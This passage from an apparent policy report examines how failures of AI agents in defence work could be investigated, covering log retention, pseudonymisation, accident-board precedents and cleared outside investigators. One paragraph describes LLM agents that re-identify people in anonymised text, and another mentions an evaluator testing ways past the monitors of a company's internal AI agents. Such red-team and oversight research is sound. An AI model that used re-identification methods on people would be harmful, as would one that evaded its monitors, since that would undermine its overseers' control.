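The GDPR allows a similar arrangement, called restriction of processing. The organisation keeps the data but may use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims, unless the person consents to others. The contractor could apply this to its maintenance logs by moving them to a locked store after 30 days and opening them only for an investigation. Managers couldn't then search old work orders to judge how fast each mechanic works, but the evidence would still exist when an inspector found the part.

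### Removing the mechanic's name

Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identity with a code and stores the key to that code elsewhere. The work order might list "M-17" as the person who removed the part, while the contractor's personnel office keeps the list that identifies M-17. An investigator could read the entry without learning the name, and ask the office to identify M-17 if the 350 hours looked wrong.

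Replacing a name with a consistent code is more useful to an investigator than leaving it blank. If the person coded as M-17 had entered the wrong hours on four other work orders, the investigator could see the pattern. But a consistent code also makes that person easier to identify, because every entry adds a detail about them. A colleague who knows who was working that day may be able to identify them from the date, the aircraft and the shift.

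Free text makes the problem much harder. The agent may have copied the name into its chain of thought, where a program that masks only the name field would miss it. Even without a name, a note from the mechanic such as "Same fault I reported in Ramstein before my knee operation" could identify them, because few people fit that description.

Search logs can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches, which included landscapers in her town and people with her surname. They had to investigate one user at a time by hand, and language models have made that work much easier.

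Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that identifies people from anonymous text in three steps. A model picks out details that could reveal identity, such as a job or a home town. The system then searches for people whose writing or profiles have similar details, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches. Earlier attacks usually needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary text. In the best result, the system correctly matched 68 per cent of the people, and 90 per cent of the matches it made were correct. The best older method matched almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

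With internet access, their agent also identified some participants in interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that widely available models with web search could do the same, linking six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications and so to their authors. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish under their own names. A mechanic with little online presence would be harder for a stranger to identify, but not for a colleague or anyone else with access to the staff rota.

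Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between logging and privacy as an open problem, partly because attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. It remains personal data for a contractor that has the key. On this reasoning, the GDPR might not apply to an outside investigator without the key, but the argument weakens as better re-identification tools give more recipients a realistic way to identify people.

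In the maintenance log, the contractor should replace the name wherever it appears, including in the chain of thought, and remove personal remarks unrelated to the part. It should still treat the edited log as personal data and limit who can read it. Heavy automatic masking would be a poor substitute, because a program that masks every number would also remove the 350 hours and the 400-hour limit, which explain the failure.

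### A short default or an incident hold

Operators commonly combine a short default retention period with a hold. A hold is an instruction to stop deleting records once somebody reports an incident. This combination keeps little personal data when no incident has been reported, and it works well if people notice the harm quickly. The table shows what would happen to the log entry in the maintenance case if the contractor imposed a hold as soon as somebody noticed the faulty release.

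| When somebody notices | With a 30-day default | With a six-month default |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 days | The hold saves the entry | The hold saves the entry |
| After six weeks | The entry is gone, but the hold saves the agent's latest 30 days of work | The hold saves the entry |
| After eight months | The entry is gone, but the hold saves the agent's latest 30 days of work | The entry is gone, but the hold saves the agent's latest six months of work |

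Recent log entries could still help after the original is gone. If they show the agent still retrieving the old engine table, investigators can infer that it probably did the same before. If the contractor has since corrected the document store, the recent entries will look normal and the cause may never be found.

A hold can also be too narrow if it saves only the entry for the faulty part. It should cover the agent's other decisions from the same period, the document store, the model version and any records at outside suppliers. Somebody has to switch off every automatic deletion, including in backups, and check that deletion has stopped.

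A longer default retention period keeps logs available if a failure is discovered late, but it exposes more data for longer. In the maintenance case, the data includes Secret flight records and export-controlled tables as well as the mechanic's name. The contractor can set the period by working out when harm is likely to appear. If the aircraft flies 25 hours a month and mechanics inspect the engine every 100 hours, the first inspection comes about four months after the part's release. A log kept for 30 days would be gone by then, while one kept for six months would leave about two months to report the problem and start a hold.

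Some harm will appear after any reasonable retention period for full logs has ended. The contractor could therefore keep a much smaller record for the life of the part, containing the release order, the time, the model version and the edition of the table that the agent received. This record would contain no personal data. Years later, an investigator could still use it to find out that the agent had used an old table, but not that it had mistaken the flight profile.

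## How do accident boards investigate secret machines?

Armed forces were investigating failures of secret machines long before AI agents existed. They keep many of their findings secret, while civil accident investigators publish most of theirs. An AI failure in a defence system could require either approach.

### Two inquiries into one crash

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety investigation board looks for the cause so the Air Force can prevent another accident. An accident investigation board collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and discipline, and writes a report for the public.

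Witnesses may hold back if the truth could end their careers. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) lets the head of a safety board promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness. The Air Force may not use the statement to punish anyone or settle who must pay damages, and won't release it under the Freedom of Information Act. A witness who lies loses this protection. The promise can also cover a foreign government with evidence, or a contractor that built or maintained the equipment.

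This safety privilege also covers the board's analysis and recommendations. It is separate from classification. Its purpose is to encourage honesty, so it applies even to statements that would not help an enemy. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains that the safety board writes its report in two parts so the facts can go to the accident board.

| | Safety board | Accident board |
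|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another accident | Preserve evidence for claims, lawsuits and discipline |
| Witnesses | May speak in confidence | Have no promise of confidentiality |
| Recorder data and maintenance records | Collects them and passes them on | Receives them in full |
| Report | Factual part goes to the accident board, and the rest stays inside the service | Public |

Suppose the worn part in the maintenance case breaks in flight. The agent's activity log would probably count as factual, like data from a flight recorder, so both boards could use it, although the flight record would still be Secret. The safety board's analysis of the log would be privileged. The Air Force already makes this distinction for computer animations, which are factual if made only from recorder data and privileged if they include the board's analysis. If staff routinely approved the agent's decisions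 without opening the engine table, the log might not show it, but an engineer might admit it in confidence.

The rules suit an AI failure less well if somebody catches it before it causes harm. Investigators can promise confidentiality after accidents involving aircraft, spacecraft, missiles or nuclear weapons. For a hazard that has yet to cause harm, such as a faulty part found before it breaks, they can do so only with special approval from a senior safety official. The Air Force also forbids anyone who advises the safety board to advise a legal investigation of the same accident. That could be a problem if only a few of the developer's engineers understood the model, because both investigations might need their help.

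### The courts and the promise of confidentiality

In 1956 a B-25 bomber crashed after taking off from Denver. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the propeller's manufacturer and demanded the Air Force's report. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Air Force withhold private parties' testimony, any conclusions based on it, and deliberations about policy. But the judges did not let it withhold everything the mechanics had found in the wreckage, reasoning that mechanics would work just as carefully if they knew a court might see their findings.

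The Air Force offered only edited extracts of the mechanics' reports, but the judges ruled that a court, not the Air Force secretary, should decide what was privileged. They distinguished the case from Reynolds, in which the government had claimed military secrets and the Supreme Court had not required it to show the crash report to a judge.

The second case began in 1973, when the engine of Captain Richard Hoover's F-106B failed and he was badly hurt ejecting. He sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. They wanted the confidential statements that Hoover and the airman who had maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators. *Machin* prevented them from getting these through the lawsuit, so two of the companies filed freedom of information requests. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they couldn't get the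 statements that way either.

Neither court tested whether the promise makes witnesses more honest. In *Weber*, the government relied on a general's affidavit saying that investigators, who could not compel testimony, needed the promise to get frank answers. The government's lawyer told the justices that the same witnesses often told the safety board more than they told the other inquiry, according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States, Petitioner v. Weber Aircraft Corporation, et al* (1984). The companies conceded that the privilege applied, so the justices assumed it did.

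The claim is plausible, but the general also credited the safety programme with a continuous fall in accidents, and that fall has not continued. Senator Warren has pointed out that the military's rate of the most serious aviation accidents rose from 1.30 per 100,000 flight hours in 2020 to 2.02 in 2024. The privilege was in force throughout that period. It may still have prevented some accidents, but the overall rate is not evidence that it did.

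### Osprey lessons that families and Congress didn't see

In 2023 a V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed off Japan and killed eight airmen. The public report blamed a fractured gear. According to Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025), the safety board's report compared the fracture with seven earlier failures going back to 2013, a pattern that someone who knew only about the broken gear would have missed.

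Lawmakers had trouble getting the details too. In June 2024 they were still waiting for information about the gearbox (Copp, 2024, *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*). A House inquiry then stalled for almost a year, which angered the families of the dead (*Osprey Safety Investigation Stalls in Congress, Angering Gold Star Families*, 2025). In December 2025 a provision attached to the annual defence bill gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to send the Senate Armed Services Committee summaries of recent safety investigations. It did not require the Pentagon to give the summaries to the families.

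The number of earlier gear failures is an engineering fact, much like the mechanics' findings in *Machin*. The Air Force could probably have published it without discouraging witnesses, unless a manufacturer had supplied it under a promise of confidentiality.

Other Osprey operators also missed information. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly the aircraft, but they had no settled way to share safety information routinely, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). They also had not decided who was responsible for ensuring that known risks were addressed. The privilege does not fully explain this, because Air Force rules let the service share privileged reports with other parts of the Pentagon to prevent accidents.

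### The Vincennes and its data tapes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. Several told investigators that the plane had been descending towards the ship, and one reported that it had sent a military identification code.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily and sent a civilian code. The radar had measured the altitude correctly, so the mistake occurred somewhere between the display and the decision to fire. Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. With only the crew's testimony, he might have concluded that the airliner had descended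 or that the radar was faulty.

The tapes could not show why people had misread the data. The system displayed altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A later theory is that the system had given the airliner's old track number to another aircraft, which was descending, and the crew looked up that aircraft instead. Similarly, in the maintenance case, a log could prove that the agent had received profile B without explaining why it used the limit for profile A.

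The Pentagon released an unclassified version of Fogarty's report in August 1988, less than seven weeks after the attack. It disclosed that the tapes conflicted with the crew's accounts, which was embarrassing for the Navy. It left out intelligence and other details of military operations and equipment, and it gave Fogarty's account of the tapes instead of the data.

The public account was less frank about the ship's location. The Pentagon at first said it was in international waters, but in 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer at the time of the attack, acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Investigators can therefore describe a technical failure honestly in a redacted report while the public remains misinformed about the operation.

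### Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. A naval court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed. Seawater would then have damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

The Navy created SUBSAFE that year. The programme covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that help it recover from flooding. For each critical part, the shipyard must have documents proving that the material and workmanship meet the standard, and auditors check them before the Navy certifies the submarine. If someone later opens a certified system for repairs, the Navy requires new evidence that it is sound.

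Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified, and no certified submarine has sunk at sea.

The earlier figure exaggerates the improvement, because it includes primitive boats from before the Second World War. Only three of the 16 sank between the end of that war and 1963. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by now, so they clearly became safer. SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the improvement, but better designs and training must also have helped.

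The Navy achieved this while most of the inquiry's records stayed closed. James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them in 2019. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the Navy to release them in monthly batches, and the first 300 pages came out that September. Outsiders had waited 57 years to check the court's reasoning. Bruce Rule, a naval acoustics expert who testified at the inquiry, has long argued that an electrical failure preceded the flooding. SUBSAFE could work even if he is right, because it deals with many possible faults instead of only the most likely one.

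So a closed community can learn from a failure without publishing the evidence. It helped that the Navy owned every submarine, controlled the shipyards' contracts and could forbid a boat to dive. The Osprey's operators were also a closed community, but nobody had that much authority over all of them, and known faults persisted for years.

### Civil rules on evidence and foreign investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents in the United States. It relies on the companies involved for technical help through what it calls the party system. An airline or manufacturer can become a party if its staff or products were involved and it can supply qualified experts. These experts work in groups, each chaired by an NTSB investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis and decides the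 probable cause.

NTSB investigators can subpoena witnesses but can't promise them confidentiality, according to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet on accident investigation. Relevant parts of witnesses' statements go into a public file. The board withholds classified and proprietary information and anything that would unduly invade a person's privacy, according to *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), a U.S. Air Force instruction for all the services.

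Federal law forbids the board to publish cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Readers learn, for example, what the pilots said about the landing approach without hearing their last moments or private conversation.

Most countries follow similar principles under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Cockpit recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions are protected from other uses, such as a prosecution. A designated authority can release them only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The authority must therefore consider whether disclosure would make future witnesses less willing to talk, as the judges in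 *Machin* also did.

The country where the accident happened leads the investigation but may delegate it, as Ukraine did to the Netherlands after the loss of flight MH17. The countries that registered, operated, designed or manufactured the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and see all relevant evidence. These countries also receive the draft report. If one of them disagrees with it, the lead country must amend the report or, if the objecting country wishes, attach that country's comments. The treaty that sets these rules covers only civil aircraft, so countries have no such rights after a military crash.

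### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter's battalion has a classified mission to evacuate senior officials if the capital comes under attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Update on Reagan Airport Crash* (2025). But that flight was a pilot's annual evaluation. Because an airliner was involved, the NTSB led the investigation, with the Army as a party.

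The helicopter's recorder yielded two hours of cockpit sound and about 13 hours of flight data. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that the recorder did not log the time or the helicopter's position. To establish times, investigators matched the moment of impact on the helicopter's recorder with the same moment on the airliner's. The researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry had to estimate times in a similar way, with fewer reference points.

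The helicopter's cockpit recording changed the explanation of the DCA midair collision between a helicopter and a jet. A controller had told the helicopter's crew that the jet was "circling" to another runway, but that word is missing from the cockpit recording because of poor reception. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that someone in the helicopter had blocked the words "pass behind that" by pressing a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds. With only the tower's recording, investigators might have concluded that the crew had ignored an instruction. People investigating an AI failure need the text that reached the model for the same reason.

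The NTSB could not obtain some records. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, refused to provide documents about its decision to downgrade the control tower's rating, saying the request was outside the scope of the investigation. The NTSB also could not find out how Army inspectors had scored the battalion's safety management as 94 per cent compliant two months before the crash. But it established that the battalion's parent brigade lacked three safety programmes that a Pentagon instruction required.

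The NTSB adopted its final report in January 2026, with eight recommendations to the Army and 33 to the FAA. The Army finished its own investigation in May but published the 50-page report only on 8 October, after months of pressure from the victims' families, according to Skores (2026), in *Army investigation into deadly midair collision made public after months of pressure*. The families had distributed a copy earlier that day. Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*, reported that the Army's investigators had identified the two broken radio transmissions as the key factor. Homendy had described both transmissions in public eight months earlier.

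The Army's lead investigator wanted helicopters to broadcast their position around Washington and in other busy airspace, even though anyone with a tracking app can follow the signal. Certain military aircraft had been exempt from broadcasting since 2018. Senators immediately cited the Army's report to support a bill narrowing that exemption, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). They had negotiated over the bill all summer, before the report was published.

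The outcome might have been different if two military aircraft had collided. The NTSB would not have led the investigation, and under the U.S. Air Force's 2004 instruction, the military would largely have decided what safety information to give the NTSB. The same would apply if the maintenance agent caused a military aircraft to crash.

### Adapting these methods to AI agents

The Air Force's distinction between facts and confidential testimony would work well for AI. Investigators can treat a model's chain of thought as factual evidence, even though it may read like a confession, because the model writes it without any promise of confidentiality. Messages that staff type to an agent are more like cockpit conversation. If people expect to see their messages in a public report, they may move awkward questions to a channel that nobody logs. The NTSB's approach to cockpit recordings would suit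 these messages. Investigators would have full access to them, but only the relevant parts would be published.

The party system would also work for AI failures. In the maintenance case, the contractor, the model's developer and the supplier of the document store could all provide experts, but an independent board would choose the questions and write the conclusions. OpenAI had much more control over the Hugging Face inquiry than these parties would have. A rule like Annex 13 could give the developer's home country a representative when a model fails abroad, though export law might stop that person from reading the engine table.

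Other features of an air accident have no close equivalent in an AI failure. A crash is hard to hide, and the wreckage gives investigators evidence that does not depend on the operator's records. Investigators of an AI agent can at best test the same model again, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. Aviation regulators also require airliners to carry recorders that meet a common standard, whereas most operators of AI agents choose what to log.

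SUBSAFE depends on a design that stays the same between repairs. An agent can behave differently after the developer updates the model, the contractor edits the system prompt, or someone replaces a document. A certificate for the model alone would soon be of little use. The contractor could require proof, as SUBSAFE does, and refuse to run the agent until someone had shown that the document store held the current engine table. The contractor would have to repeat the check after every change. This would catch an old table but not a mistaken flight profile.

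The Navy could pass on what it learned from *Thresher* to everyone who built or sailed its submarines. An AI model may have thousands of operators, including competitors and foreign governments, who need the lesson without the secrets. The Air Force separates the two by removing confidential statements, names, dates, places, serial numbers and anything else that would identify the accident. The remaining findings are no longer privileged. The maintenance investigators could similarly warn every user of the search software that it may return superseded tables, without mentioning the contractor or the engine. But the Air Force acknowledges that it can't disguise some accidents because they are too well known or too unusual. An AI failure would be just as hard to disguise if only one agency used the system.

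## Can cleared outsiders investigate on the public's behalf?

The military mostly investigates its own accidents, and OpenAI chose what outsiders could publish about its agents. Another option is to appoint a cleared investigator, someone from outside the body under investigation who has clearance and permission to read its secret records. The public can't check those records, so it has to rely on the investigator's account. Five past inquiries suggest that this can work. Getting clearance was seldom the hardest part. It mattered more whether the investigators could search the records themselves, and who could refuse them a document or end their work.

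### From application to publication

In the United States, a person can get a security clearance only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors them for work that requires one. The candidate fills out Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that covers matters such as foreign contacts, debts and past addresses. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to trust the person (adjudication). With rare exceptions, only citizens qualify. In the maintenance case, a foreign specialist with a green card could read the engine table under export law, but she usually couldn't get a clearance to read the Secret flight record.

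ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported these average times in 2026 for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Background investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gave government-wide clearance times of 92 days for Secret and 205 days for Top Secret. Like some other official figures, these look better because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Intelligence agencies can take longer. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, their vetting takes nine to 12 months on average, may include a polygraph test, and may not be faster for someone who already has a clearance.

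An investigator in the maintenance case who had no clearance at the start would wait about six and a half months to open the flight record. If the contractor kept its logs for only six months, the entry would be deleted by then. The contractor would have to stop deleting logs before the vetting finished, and preferably before it began.

Even with a clearance, an investigator has to persuade whoever controls a record that they need to know what is in it. The Dutch Safety Board found a weakness in this rule when it studied how airlines handle secret warnings. An airline's security department decides what its risk analysts need to know, so it can leave out something important without either side realising.

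The investigator also signs a secrecy agreement, which normally binds them for life, and reads the records in an approved room on an approved computer. In rooms for the most sensitive intelligence, visitors leave their phones outside and can't take their notes out until someone has checked the classification. People investigating AI also need computing power in the room. METR's team had AI agents do most of its reading at OpenAI, and on a classified network it would need a model the government had approved for use there. Small organisations don't always have to build their own room. NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the US government on contractors' handling of secrets, heard that small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems.

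The last step is review before publication. The standard US agreement tells signers to ask an official if they are unsure whether something is classified. The agreement for the most sensitive intelligence requires them to submit relevant drafts, and the agency should respond within 30 working days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

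### Five inquiries into secret records

The table compares the five inquiries. Each of them depended in some way on the organisation it was examining.

| Inquiry | Who had clearance | What they could read | Who controlled the workplace | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch intelligence before the loss of flight MH17 | A standing intelligence review committee | All the relevant state secrets | The intelligence services ran the systems it searched | A full report with no secret appendix |
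| CIA detention and interrogation | Senate committee staff | About 6.3 million pages that the CIA had screened | The CIA | A summary of about 500 pages from a study of 6,700 |
| Safety at US nuclear weapons sites | Staff of an independent safety board | By law, whatever the board considers necessary, but less in practice | The Energy Department and its contractors | Safety recommendations and a list of refused requests |
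| The 2023 Microsoft email intrusion | Officials and private experts, where the material was classified | Mainly what Microsoft and others volunteered | The Department of Homeland Security | A full and very critical report |
| Huawei equipment in British networks | The staff of a Huawei-funded centre | Huawei's source code | Huawei, under an oversight board | Annual findings without details of individual flaws |

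### What Dutch intelligence knew before MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. The Dutch Safety Board, which led the civil investigation, wanted to know whether the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services had seen the danger. It asked the responsible ministers to request an inquiry from CTIVD, the committee that checks whether the services act lawfully. CTIVD (2015) delivered its report in April 2015, and the Safety Board published it in full that October as an appendix to its own report.

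CTIVD first studied documents that the services had gathered for their internal reviews and conducted 20 interviews with 17 people, mostly intelligence staff. It then searched the services' digital systems itself to check whether they had missed anything relevant. The METR team had to ask OpenAI's staff to run such searches. CTIVD could therefore state with some confidence that it had a complete picture, and that no other outside body had seen all the secret material. The ministers could check the report for state secrets before publication.

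CTIVD found no sign that the services had known of a specific threat to airliners, and the Dutch Safety Board appendix gives enough detail for readers to understand why. On 29 June, separatists had captured a Ukrainian base with Buk missile systems, which can reach an airliner at cruising altitude. Military intelligence began receiving reports of the capture the next day, but in July several reliable sources indicated that the systems at the base did not work. The committee published all of this without naming any document or source.

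The Safety Board was more critical of how people judged such information. The services recognised a threat only when somebody had both the weapons and the intention to attack, and CTIVD called their criteria an effective basis for assessment. The Safety Board argued that powerful weapons in a conflict zone endanger airliners even if nobody means to hit one. So the cleared committee could establish what the services knew, but it did not question their definition of a threat. Investigators without the same access did, and they could do so because the public report included the services' criteria. An AI investigator should likewise publish the standard used to judge an agent, even if the log remains secret.

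### Senate staff on the CIA's computers

In March 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began to examine how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. According to the committee's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the investigation grew out of an earlier inquiry into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. The investigators had clearances and the authority of Congress, but the CIA would not send its records to the Senate. Instead, the investigators worked in Virginia, in a building and on a network, called RDINet, that the CIA provided. CIA contractors read each document before releasing it to them.

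The committee spent more than five years and $40 million reviewing about 6.3 million pages, according to KEYT, a California television station. It approved the study in December 2012, and by then its staff had averaged about 140,000 pages a month. The public got the summary two years later.

The CIA's control of the network caused trouble twice. In 2010 the committee's staff discovered that more than 900 documents or pages had disappeared from it. The CIA had removed them. Later the staff obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. The CIA believed they should not have it, and its employees searched the network to find out how they got it. The agency's inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly entered the committee's shared drive, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologised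 to the committee's leaders, but a panel he appointed recommended no punishment.

The search is a warning for AI investigators who work on a company's or an agency's computers. Their queries and notes show which explanations they are considering, and an administrator who reads this material can prepare a defence or restrict the next request. The company or agency can provide the building and electricity without running the investigators' machines. If it must run them, somebody else should keep the record of who logs in.

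The committee still published findings that were very damaging to the CIA. Feinstein (2014) announced the release of the summary on 9 December in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the summary's two main conclusions were that the CIA had misrepresented its interrogation methods and exaggerated how well they worked. Republican senators had taken no part in the study, and six of them dissented. The other 6,000 or so pages remain classified, so readers trying to settle the disagreement can't examine most of the evidence.

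### The nuclear safety board and its missing documents

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has had the longest argument over access. Congress created it in 1988 to give independent advice on safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It can't regulate the sites, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. In 2018 it had about 100 staff, including eight inspectors based permanently at five sites, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

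In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which required contractors to get permission before dealing with the DNFSB and denied it documents about decisions not yet made. DNFSB's *Board Concerns with Order 140.1* also objects to the order's definition of public health and safety, which covered people beyond a site's boundary but not the workers inside, and to its exemption for some less hazardous nuclear facilities. In a letter that year, the DNFSB (2018) argued that the law let the board, not the department, decide what fell under the board's oversight. Federal auditors largely agreed, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not. The department had revised the order by then, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reports that the auditors were still concerned.

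Congress had meanwhile changed the law so that the energy secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The DNFSB may read drafts and internal deliberations but may not publish them, and it must tell Congress twice a year about any refusals. This seemed to work for a time, and the DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025.

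The argument resumed in March 2026, when two senior Energy Department officials told the managers of its sites to withhold draft standards and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the DNFSB's authority. The officials argued that the DNFSB only gives advice and had sometimes asked for more than the law allows, and that the department must protect the president's and secretary's confidential deliberations. The DNFSB (2026) replied in April that these instructions contradicted the law. The officials had cited a provision that excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the DNFSB's work, but they had left out the next sentence, which gives the DNFSB any weapons information it needs.

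By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests. In its report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. Its staff could no longer listen to a regular call where sites shared safety lessons. The department blacked out parts of the Nevada site's reports because it considered those parts outside the DNFSB's remit. The DNFSB also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Stray current from a faulty tester could be dangerous. The DNFSB had asked for 33 documents, and the department had met twice with DNFSB staff before suspending its help to consider whether the review was lawful. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

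The department refused because it decided that certain records lay outside the inspectors' job, not because anyone lacked a clearance. That decision is hard to dispute without reading the records. In the maintenance case, the contractor could refuse to provide the change history of its document store on the grounds that the inquiry was about the agent, even though that history might show that the agent had correctly applied an old table. An investigator should therefore have the legal power to obtain any record the investigator considers relevant. The DNFSB's experience suggests that investigators also need a quick way to enforce this power, since the law already favours the DNFSB and the department still refused.

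Vacant seats have also weakened the DNFSB. It lacks a quorum, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reports that a member's departure prolonged the problem. Some department officials cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The DNFSB maintains that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

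In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of senior US officials. The year before, the Department of Homeland Security had created the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major intrusions. According to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*, the board combined government officials with private experts. The board could not compel a company to provide evidence, but Microsoft cooperated.

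In its spring 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The hackers had used a stolen signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft had suggested publicly that they got the key from a file created when a system crashed, but it no longer had logs that could confirm this. The board had no subpoena power, but its repeated questions led Microsoft to correct its account in March 2024 to say that it had not found such a file containing the key. The board could not recover the deleted logs, and the public still does not know how the hackers got the key.

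Voluntary cooperation made the inquiry possible, but the board's existence depended on the department. In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating how another group of Chinese hackers, Salt Typhoon, had broken into nine US telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reports. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out its procedures, and a former member expected that any successors would have to start again. A standing AI investigator would need members whom the executive can't remove during an inquiry.

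### The centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 so that British experts could look for weaknesses in its equipment. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held the highest British clearance and could read source code that the company kept secret from its competitors.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised this as self-policing. The government gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a larger role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and in 2014 it set up an oversight board led by a GCHQ official. Huawei also had seats on the board. Auditors checked every year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

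The arrangement produced some of the harshest public criticism of Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the oversight board could offer only limited assurance that the equipment posed no risk to national security. A year later it reported serious new problems and no material progress on the old ones. It attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. The published reports explained what was wrong with Huawei's methods without listing flaws that hackers could exploit. In 2020 the government ordered Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions had made the company's future chip supply unreliable.

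The centre's staff also struggled for years to confirm that the source code they had read would produce the software in use. Phone networks run compiled software, which a program produces from source code, so if the two didn't match, the staff had examined the wrong code. A cleared expert in the maintenance case would have the same problem if the developer had updated the model since the engine part's release.

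### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators into their secret systems. Early in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR's team had only six days at OpenAI that summer.

Companies set these terms by contract. Evaluators usually sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company may review what they write. In 2025 METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication. A government reviewer is supposed to remove only information the law protects, but a company can negotiate the right to remove anything it considers confidential.

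A developer's permission also doesn't extend to its customers. An evaluator inside Anthropic might study the model behind the maintenance agent, but Anthropic has told a court that it can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. To read the log, the evaluator would still need a clearance and the cooperation of the contractor and the Air Force.

### Objections to relying on cleared investigators

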